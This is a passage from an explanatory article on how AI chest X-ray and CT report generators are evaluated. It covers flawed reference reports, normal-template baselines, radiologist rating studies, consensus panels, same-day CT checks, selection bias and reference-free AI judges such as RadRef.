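The imitator now scores highest, followed by the second radiologist and then the perfect model. The second radiologist overtakes the perfect model once the two radiologists share about half of their 150 errors. A larger test set does not correct the ranking, because every new reference contains the same habits.

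Something similar happened with consolidation in the Cambridge study. When the models were scored against the hospital's own reports, 12 models trained on those reports scored higher than the model that had been most accurate.

The gap may be much larger in practice than in the example. The Cambridge image readers marked 794 findings, and the report labels included 325 of them. If the image readers were right and the reports contained no false findings, a model that reported exactly what was on the images would get an F1 of 650 ÷ 1,119, or 0.58. MAIRA-X got an F1 of 0.63 when Sharma and colleagues scored it on 14 labels against the Mayo Clinic's reports. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the hospitals and labels differ, and the image readers certainly made mistakes too. But a model that has learned a hospital's reporting habits could plausibly already score higher than one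 that described the image perfectly.

### Scores between two acceptable reports

Scoring one radiologist's reports against another's on the same X-rays would directly show what score a competent radiologist gets, but the public collections have only one report per study.

The Mayo Clinic reader study offers an indirect comparison because its reviewers corrected both the original reports and MAIRA-X's. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Sharma and colleagues scored each report against its own corrected version, and MAIRA-X's reports against the originals. These are the results, out of 100, for the 300 studies that matched the hospital's usual patients. RadFact uses a language model to check whether one report supports each statement in the other.

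| Comparison | ROUGE-L | F1 on 14 labels | RadFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X's report against the original report | 36.0 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| MAIRA-X's report against its corrected version | 96.9 | 94.1 | 97.0 |
| Original report against its corrected version | 98.1 | 96.9 | 97.8 |

The scores in the last two rows mainly show that the reviewers changed little, and don't compare radiologists with each other. A reviewer who changes a sentence or two of a finished text will always produce something very similar, and may overlook what the text leaves out.

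Reviewers found errors in only 2–3% of the sentences in both MAIRA-X's reports and the originals, yet about 30% of the statements in MAIRA-X's reports had no support in the originals. Most of this mismatch must therefore come from differences the reviewers accepted, such as an old fracture that only one of the reports mentions. Two reports can both be acceptable to radiologists and still score about 66 on RadFact when one is the reference for the other.

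An independent report by a Mayo radiologist might score higher or lower than MAIRA-X's. The model had learned the hospital's style from more than a million reports and also received the previous report, which should raise its agreement with the original, but it made more errors than the radiologists, which should reduce that agreement.

Comparing scores under the two standards can also help separate real weaknesses from differences in content that don't matter. In the 300 studies chosen for their lines and tubes, MAIRA-X's reports had a ROUGE-L of 34 against the original reports and 97 against the corrected versions of its own reports. Their F1 for misplaced devices rose only from 46 to 50, while the original reports scored 87 against their own corrected versions. MAIRA-X really did have trouble with misplaced devices, which its overall scores against the corrected versions, all above 90,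 did not show.

### A report written without looking at the image

Scores need a lower point of comparison as well as an upper one. Corbière and colleagues asked how well a model would score if it ignored the image and wrote the same normal report for every patient.

Their metric, RadMatch, has three stages. A language model first splits the reference and the draft into single findings and rates the importance of each, from routine to critical. It then pairs findings that concern the same organ and abnormality, even if one report describes the abnormality as present and the other as absent. Finally, rules and the language model together grade the differences. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors per report.

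The design removes some effects of style, because omitting or adding a routine normal statement does not count as an error. But leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor ordered the scan to look for an embolism.

RadMatch matched radiologists' error counts more closely than earlier metrics did on four sets of test reports. On one set, of chest and abdominal CT reports, its correlation with the radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.45, and the radiologists' correlation with each other was 0.40. This set can hardly show whether a future metric is better, because the radiologists don't agree closely enough on which errors are significant. Their correlation with each other on the total number of errors was much higher, at 0.69.

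Three radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had labeled significant, they agreed with that label for 75.

The normal template was surprisingly hard to beat:

| Test set | Significant errors per report, template | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| Indiana collection (chest X-ray) | 0.38 | 0.37 |
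| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | 1.67 |

Three of the ten chest X-ray models did significantly better than the template on MIMIC-CXR. Across three collections, only six of 30 results were significantly better. Patients in the Indiana collection are mostly healthy, with 0.65 significant findings per report, so a model that doesn't use the image does almost as well as the best model that uses it. Researchers can therefore learn very little from that collection about how well a good model detects disease.

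CT models did worse. Corbière and colleagues tested 13 of them on four collections, which gave 41 results. In 38 of these, the model made significantly more errors than the template, up to 3.2 more per report. Outside CT-RATE, the models found at most a quarter of the significant findings, and their false claims outweighed what they got right.

The template has an unfair advantage, however, because RadMatch treats anything missing from the reference as absent from the patient. Suppose a scan shows a small nodule that the radiologist left out. RadMatch counts an error against a model that reports the nodule and none against the template, whereas scoring against the scan would count the error against the template instead. Every such omission therefore shifts the comparison by two errors in the template's favour.

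Corbière and colleagues calculated how common these omissions would have to be to change the result. On two of the CT collections, no model would match the template unless at least 43% and 69%, respectively, of its apparently false claims were not errors. Radiologists leave out a large share of minor findings, but these claims concern findings that would need at least a follow-up, so omissions on that scale seem unlikely.

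Some of the false claims can't be the radiologist's fault. The CT model Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of the studies in one collection, and in 86% of those in which the radiologist had described a prostate.

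## Judging reports without treating one as correct

If a reference report leaves out a nodule, a score based on that report penalises any model that mentions the nodule. To avoid this, researchers can ask radiologists to look at the X-ray and rate the reports, have a panel agree on what the X-ray shows, use a CT scan from the same day, or have another AI model check the report against the image. All of these methods also produce errors.

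### Radiologists as judges

In the simplest design, a radiologist sees an X-ray with two unlabelled reports, one from the archive and one from a model, and picks the better one. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) ran an early such test in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*. They tested Flamingo-CXR, which Google built by fine-tuning a general image-and-text model on chest X-rays. Sixteen radiologists in India compared reports for X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from five centres of an Indian hospital group. Two radiologists judged each case and could also call the reports equal.

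Radiologists rated Flamingo-CXR's report at least as good as the original in 43% of the American cases and 60% of the Indian ones. The paper's abstract says that at least one of two radiologists preferred the AI report in over 60% of cases in both collections, but the results section shows that this includes cases they called equal. If two raters each accepted 43% of the AI reports, independently of each other, at least one would accept the report in 68% of cases, because 1 − 0.57² = 0.68. The abstract's higher figure therefore mostly reflects having two raters.

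Even the 60% is hard to interpret, because it depends on how often raters call a tie. If the two reports are equally good, the AI report should be rated "at least as good" in 50% of cases when raters never call a tie, and in 60% when they call a tie in a fifth of cases.

Tanno and colleagues also had radiologists correct reports one at a time, without knowing who had written them. On abnormal American X-rays, they found 0.41 errors per AI report and 0.13 per original. On abnormal Indian X-rays, the AI reports had slightly fewer errors than the originals, 0.12 against 0.15. The Indian reports were less detailed and followed templates more closely, which probably made them easier to learn.

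Both comparisons have flaws that affect the two kinds of report differently. The raters saw only a frontal X-ray, while the original radiologists had the patient's history and earlier images, so the raters could have marked a correct remark about change since the last scan as an error. The raters also recorded each error by selecting the passage they disagreed with, so the counts probably understate omissions, which have no passage to select.

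In a further round, two other radiologists compared each corrected AI report with the original. At least one of them accepted the corrected report in 66% of the American cases, up from 54% before correction. In the remaining third, both preferred the original. Some of the corrections were clumsy, such as replacing a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly", but some of the preference for the originals must be a matter of taste.

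The study's published version, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2025), gives much higher error rates. In 24.8% of inpatient and outpatient cases, both the AI and the human report contained a clinically significant error. Only the AI report did in another 22.8%, and only the human report in 14.0%. About 39% of the radiologists' reports therefore contained a significant error, roughly eight times the rate Aidoc's reviewers found in signed chest X-ray reports. Radiologists' skill can't vary that much from place to place, so most of the difference must come from who counted the errors and how.

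### What "acceptable" means

Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues, in *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, tested a newer model, CXRMate-2, at a hospital in Brisbane. Three consultant radiologists each compared AI and original reports for 120 X-rays, chosen to cover eight common findings. The team counted an AI report as acceptable if the rater preferred it or rated it equal to the original. The acceptability rate was 43% overall, 46% for simple pleural effusions and 33% for congestion of the lungs. Raters who preferred the radiologist's report usually did so because it included more of the findings or made fewer false claims. Raters more often favored the AI reports for readability.

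A South Korean team led by Eui Jin Hwang also rated reports as "acceptable", but by a much easier test. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers the study, published in *Radiology* in September 2025. Seven chest radiologists judged each report on its own, so a report could be acceptable even if a better one existed. Under the standard criterion, which allowed minor revisions, 88.4% of the reports by the AI model KARA-CXR and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports were acceptable. Under the stringent criterion, which allowed no revision, the figures were 66.8% and 75.7%.

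ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study of X-rays from 1,539 people, drawn from intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and a public outpatient collection. The comparison with radiologists covered every setting except intensive care, where X-rays are especially hard to read.

KARA-CXR flagged 81.2% of the X-rays with an abnormality that needed follow-up, and the radiologists' reports flagged 59.4%. But it also raised false alarms on 19.0% of the X-rays without such an abnormality, compared with 6.4% for the radiologists. The model combines a classifier for abnormalities with a text generator, so its developers may have been able to set a threshold that most report-generation models lack. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on the setting. In a health checkup, where nearly everyone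 is well, the model's false-alarm rate would send many healthy people for further scans. Most of the seven radiologists thought the model's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

Lim and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Hwang's study, used the same two criteria on emergency patients in Seoul. They compared the hospital's original reports with those of five models, and three chest radiologists rated all six reports for each of 478 X-rays. This time a model from KARA-CXR's maker, Soombit.ai, did clearly better than the radiologists:

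| Model | Study | What counted as success | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-CXR, US cases | Tanno and colleagues | Preferred or equal to the original | 43% | Not applicable |
| Flamingo-CXR, Indian cases | Tanno and colleagues | Preferred or equal to the original | 60% | Not applicable |
| CXRMate-2 | Nicolson and colleagues | Preferred or equal to the original | 43% | Not applicable |
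| KARA-CXR | Hwang's team | Usable with at most minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| KARA-CXR | Hwang's team | Usable without revision | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| AIRead | Lim and colleagues | Usable with at most minor revision | 84.5% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | Lim and colleagues | Usable without revision | 58.2% | 43.5% |

The AI results differ little between the two Korean studies, but the radiologists' results fell by 15 and 32 percentage points. Several things could explain this. Every patient in Lim's study was ill enough to need a CT scan the same day, whereas Hwang's included people at routine checkups. The Seoul reports were also very short, so a strict rater could easily want more detail. From March 2024, a strike by trainee doctors left the hospital's senior radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. Raters who see six reports side by side may also notice a nodule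 because one report mentions it, then mark down the others for leaving it out.

The three raters in Lim's study were also among its authors, and at least one other author works for Soombit.ai. The raters were not told which source each report came from, but they must sometimes have recognized MedGemma's reports by their great length.

The other four models' reports met the standard criterion for acceptability less often than the radiologists' did, at rates of 41.1% to 71.4%. The raters also found information that a single frontal X-ray can't provide, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, in 5.4% to 17.4% of these models' reports, compared with 0.3% of AIRead's and 0.1% of the radiologists'.

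A high percentage is hard to interpret when the same raters don't also judge human reports. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), one radiologist assessed a model's reports on 135 X-rays and two others reviewed the assessments. They judged 89.6% of the reports "overall correct", including the 28.9% with minor omissions. They didn't rate the original radiologists' reports, which could have scored higher or lower on the same scale.

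### Case mix and the choice of raters

The mix of patients can change a result as much as the definition. Only a fifth of the Indian X-rays in the Flamingo-CXR test were normal. Raters accepted the model's reports for about 85% of the normal X-rays and 60% of all X-rays, so they must have accepted about 54% for the abnormal ones. At a clinic where four fifths of X-rays are normal, the same rates for normal and abnormal X-rays would give an overall acceptance rate of nearly 80%.

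Raters also differ by profession. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023), emergency physicians rated reports on 500 X-rays. They found an AI model's reports about as accurate as those of the hospital's own radiologists, and better written than those of a remote reading service. Emergency physicians know what they need from a report, but they are presumably less likely than a radiologist to notice that it omits a faint nodule. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, which covers MRI of the lower back, a senior radiologist and two residents all rated radiologists' reports higher than a language model's. The senior radiologist gave the radiologists' conclusions a median score of 4 and the model's a median of 2.

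Individual raters often disagree too. The three Brisbane radiologists all made the same choice for only 36% of the X-rays, and their agreement was not far above chance (kappa 0.128). Reviewers in the Mayo Clinic study of MAIRA-X disagreed about most errors.

As with errors in reference reports, a large enough test averages out random differences between raters but not a preference they all share. If Korean radiologists favour concise reports, adding more Korean raters would not remove the effect of that preference.

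### What a panel removes and what it keeps

Another approach is to have several radiologists agree on what an X-ray shows, and then check every report against their answer. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, six radiologists each read 1,100 chest X-rays alone. They then formed two panels of three, and each panel discussed its disagreements online. This let the researchers measure how often the two panels agreed.

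Majority voting improved agreement for all six findings. Discussion improved it further for an enlarged heart, fractures and pneumothorax, mainly because readers accepted findings they had at first missed. Two rounds settled most disagreements.

The reason discussion helps with missed findings becomes clear from an earlier example, in which 80 of 100 effusions were easy and radiologists missed 5% of them, while the other 20 were hard and they missed 80%. Suppose each reader also reports an effusion on 5% of the X-rays that don't have one, and that the three readers' errors on any one X-ray are independent:

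| Rule for calling an effusion | Missed, out of 100 effusions | False alarms, per 100 X-rays without one |
|---|---|---|
| One reader reports it | 20 | 5 |
| At least two of three readers report it | 18.5 | 0.7 |
| Any one of three readers reports it | 10 | 14 |

The majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms and most of the careless misses, but it outvotes the one reader who spots a hard effusion. Counting any reader's positive call, which the researchers also recommend for some findings, halves the misses but adds many false alarms. A discussion can in principle keep both errors low, if the reader who noticed the effusion can point it out and the others can tell a good argument from a bad one. But a confident or senior reader may win the argument without being right.

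In this example, about half of the hard effusions go unseen by all three readers, so discussion cannot recover them. Even six readers would all miss about a quarter. Two panels can therefore agree closely while making the same omissions, so the agreement measured in the study shows that a panel's answer is repeatable, not that it is correct.

Panels are also expensive, so some projects start from the archived reports. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract findings from reports and a second language model to sort them under 12 labels. Seventeen chest radiologists then checked the labels against 1,000 X-rays, three radiologists to each, without seeing the reports. The team kept only the 381 X-rays for which at least two radiologists fully agreed with the suggested labels, and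 chose 200 of those as the benchmark, favouring rare findings and patients with several findings.

This gives clean labels, but it discards the X-rays most useful for testing whether a model can be more accurate than the archived reports. If a report missed a nodule that the panel saw, the panel would have rejected the labels and the X-ray would have dropped out. The rule also removes subtle cases, because radiologists were supposed to answer "agree mostly" when a finding was faint or open to interpretation. Some of the 619 X-rays were probably rejected because the language models had misread or mislabelled the report, so the number isn't an error rate for radiologists.

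Agreement between individual radiologists and the majority was lowest for airspace opacity, with a kappa of 0.48. Kappa was above 0.7 for most other labels. These values are somewhat inflated because each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority.

A panel that reads X-rays without the patient's history also has its own conventions. Fytas and colleagues point out that a classifier that appears to beat radiologists on such a panel's labels may only be matching those conventions more closely. A panel that answers yes or no for a dozen findings also doesn't assess the rest of the report, such as where a catheter ends or whether an effusion has grown.

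### Checking X-ray reports against CT

CT shows much more than an X-ray, so a scan from the same day can reveal findings that every X-ray reader overlooked. Lim and colleagues used this as a second test of the reports they had rated. One of the three raters reviewed each patient's CT for a fixed list of abnormalities, after the rating had finished, and software extracted the same findings from the X-ray reports. For each finding, the table gives the share of patients who had it on CT and whose report mentioned it (sensitivity), then the share of patients without it whose report did not claim it (specificity):

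| Finding on CT (patients) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (257) | 61% / 85% | 78% / 71% | 77% / 48% |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 43% / 97% | 68% / 92% | 72% / 75% |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 21% / 98% | 87% / 78% | 73% / 81% |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 21% / 97% | 37% / 87% | 27% / 83% |
| Fluid around the heart (59) | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 5% / 98% |

AIRead was clearly better than the radiologists' reports on pleural effusion, finding 51 more effusions with only 15 more false alarms. On lung opacity, it found 44 more cases but raised 32 more false alarms, which looks mostly like a lower threshold for reporting. The raters, who saw only the X-rays, had preferred AIRead overall. The CT results suggest that they were rewarding both its accuracy and its tendency to mention more findings.

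The radiologists' figures measure what they wrote, and such short reports may leave out much of what they saw. Lim and colleagues also note that some radiologists may have finalised the X-ray report after seeing the CT, which would make the reports look better than they would have from the X-ray alone.

In the last row, neither the radiologists' reports nor the AIRead reports mentioned the fluid around the heart in any of 59 patients, or the miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through both lungs) in any of ten. X-rays often can't show these findings, so counting them as misses reflects the limits of X-rays and doesn't help researchers judge which report is better.

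### Who gets a CT scan

Doctors order CT selectively. In Lim's study, the patients all had a fever or symptoms such as breathlessness or cough, and only 16% of the CT scans were normal. The test leaves out people whose doctors needed only the X-ray and people who felt well enough to go home.

This can bias the comparison between a model and a radiologist in either direction, because the doctor who decides whether to order a CT has usually read the radiologist's report and not the model's. In an invented example, 200 emergency patients have pneumonia, and the radiologist's X-ray reports identify it in 120 of them, or 60%. A model also identifies 60%, so the two are equally good at detecting it, and the model's misses are independent of the radiologist's.

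| Who gets a CT | Pneumonia patients scanned | Radiologist's sensitivity among them | Model's sensitivity among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of those whose report mentions pneumonia, a fifth of the rest | 76 | 79% | 60% |
| A fifth of those whose report mentions pneumonia, half of the rest | 64 | 38% | 60% |

The second row describes doctors who order CT to confirm what the report found, and the third describes doctors who order it when the report doesn't explain why the patient is so ill. Both happen in any emergency department. About two thirds of the X-ray reports in Seoul mentioned an abnormality, but we can't tell from that which motive was more common, so AIRead's measured lead over the radiologists could be somewhat too large or too small. Comparisons between two models are safer, because neither model's report influenced who got scanned.

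A tissue diagnosis is stronger proof than a CT scan, but even fewer patients get one, mostly after somebody has seen something suspicious. Records of later illness cover more patients, including some whose scans everyone thought were normal, and are good for finding missed cancers. But a cancer found a year later may not have been visible on the original image, and hindsight makes radiologists too ready to believe that it was. Patients who move to another hospital may also wrongly count as healthy. Researchers could avoid most of these biases by giving a random sample of patients a CT whatever their X-ray report said, though this would expose people who don't need the scan to extra radiation.

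### Using another AI model as the judge

Unlike these standards, a reference-free metric is quick enough to check every draft on the day a model writes it, because it needs only the X-ray, the draft and the reason for the examination. It can also detect a finding that both the draft and the radiologist's report left out, which comparing the two texts cannot do.

*RadRef* describes a metric that works from a list of 69 chest findings:

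1. An image model, the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, answers two opposite questions about each finding: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the two gives a probability. A model that tends to say yes to everything ends up near 50%, and not at a confident wrong answer.
2. A second image model describes the X-ray five times without any prompting about particular findings. If four of the five descriptions mention an effusion, the probability of an effusion can't be lower than 80%.
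3. A language model sorts the report's statements into findings it reports, findings it rules out and findings it doesn't mention.
4. A formula compares the report with the probabilities.

The formula starts from the squared error of a forecast. Suppose the probability of an effusion is 0.8. A report that mentions one amounts to a forecast of 1, and its expected squared error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Silence counts as a forecast of one half, which always has a squared error of 0.25. Mentioning the effusion therefore earns 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 points. In general:

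> Finding reported: probability − 0.75
>
> Finding ruled out: 0.25 − probability
>
> Finding not mentioned: 0

The metric then gives more weight to findings relevant to the doctor's question and less to uncertain ones, adds everything up, and divides the total by the best score any report on that X-ray could have earned.

In one real case, the radiologist mentioned a possible effusion, which had a probability of 0.80. MAIRA-2 left it out and instead described a widened centre of the chest, which had a probability of 0.36. Both reports ruled out a pneumothorax. The radiologist's report scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2's scored 0.04. One of the study's radiologists had independently marked the missing effusion as an omission.

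This formula penalizes omissions only lightly. By leaving out the effusion, MAIRA-2 gave up only the 0.05 points it might have earned, before weighting, while it lost 0.39 for the doubtful claim about the centre of the chest. An empty report always scores zero, which was higher than the score of MAIRA-2's report on 31% of 150 test X-rays. The metric also doesn't account for a finding's side, size or change over time, so "small left pleural effusion" gets full credit even when the fluid is on the right.

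### How well RadRef agrees with radiologists

For 100 MIMIC-CXR studies, two radiologists marked the errors in the original report and in one written by a model, either MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad, without knowing which was which. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure agreement on which of the two reports on each X-ray had more omissions. Tau is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.295 between RadRef and the radiologists, and 0.386 between the two radiologists.

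RadRef appears nearly as good as a second radiologist, but the comparison slightly favors it because its target is the average of both radiologists, which is less erratic than either one alone. With 100 X-rays, the margins of error are also wide, at 0.10–0.47 for RadRef and 0.20–0.55 for the radiologists. The two radiologists also agree only weakly with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

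RadRef did worse when the researchers ranked the 100 AI reports across different patients. For omissions, it ordered pairs of reports the same way as one radiologist 64% of the time and the other 53%, while guessing would give 50%. For false findings, it was no better than guessing, at 50% and 52%. CRIMSON, which compares each AI report with a radiologist's report, agreed with each radiologist 76% of the time. A separate version of RadRef that counts only claims with a very low probability reached 53% and 62%. So a radiologist's report, despite its gaps, is still useful evidence of whether a model has made something up.

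### When the judge learned from the same reports

A reference-free metric uses an image model's reading in place of one radiologist's, so it can be no better than that model. *RadRef* swapped in three other image models and tested each on 200 reports that radiologists had already graded for errors. Excluding ties, the metric favoured the report with fewer errors 73% of the time with the large MedGemma, 69% with Lingshu, 60% with RadVLM and 43% with a small version of MedGemma, which is no better than chance. The small version gave an average probability of 0.75 to findings that a draft claimed but the radiologist had ruled out.

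A judge can also be weaker than the model it judges. In the Seoul study, MedGemma's reports had about the same sensitivity for pleural effusion as AIRead's but far more false alarms. Lim and colleagues may have used a different size of MedGemma, and writing a report differs from answering yes or no. Still, a judge with that many false alarms would penalise some of AIRead's correct reports for disagreeing with it.

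A judge trained on archived reports may share their habitual omissions. If it gives enlarged hearts in intensive care patients a low probability, a model that leaves them out loses nothing, and a model that correctly reports them loses points. MedGemma may have been trained on the MIMIC-CXR data used in these tests, and the researchers used the radiologists' reports as the standard when they measured how accurate its probabilities were. Using MedGemma to judge its own reports would be worse, because the same mistakes would appear in both the reports and the judgments.

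A judge's verdict also depends on how it handles findings missing from its own reading of the X-ray. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, trained one model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray, and had a second model use the checklist to accept or reject sentences from reports. When a sentence correctly ruled out a finding that the checklist didn't mention, the eight checking models they compared accepted it at rates ranging from 1% to 97%. Two teams that used different checkers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reports.

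On a set of 500 X-rays, 23% of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero on RadRef, lower than an empty report would score. Some of those reports may contain real errors, and in other cases the image model, MedGemma, is probably wrong. Replacing MedGemma with Lingshu changes the share of reports below zero by 15 percentage points. A panel or a same-day CT could show which reports are wrong, but the researchers did not have anyone re-examine those cases.
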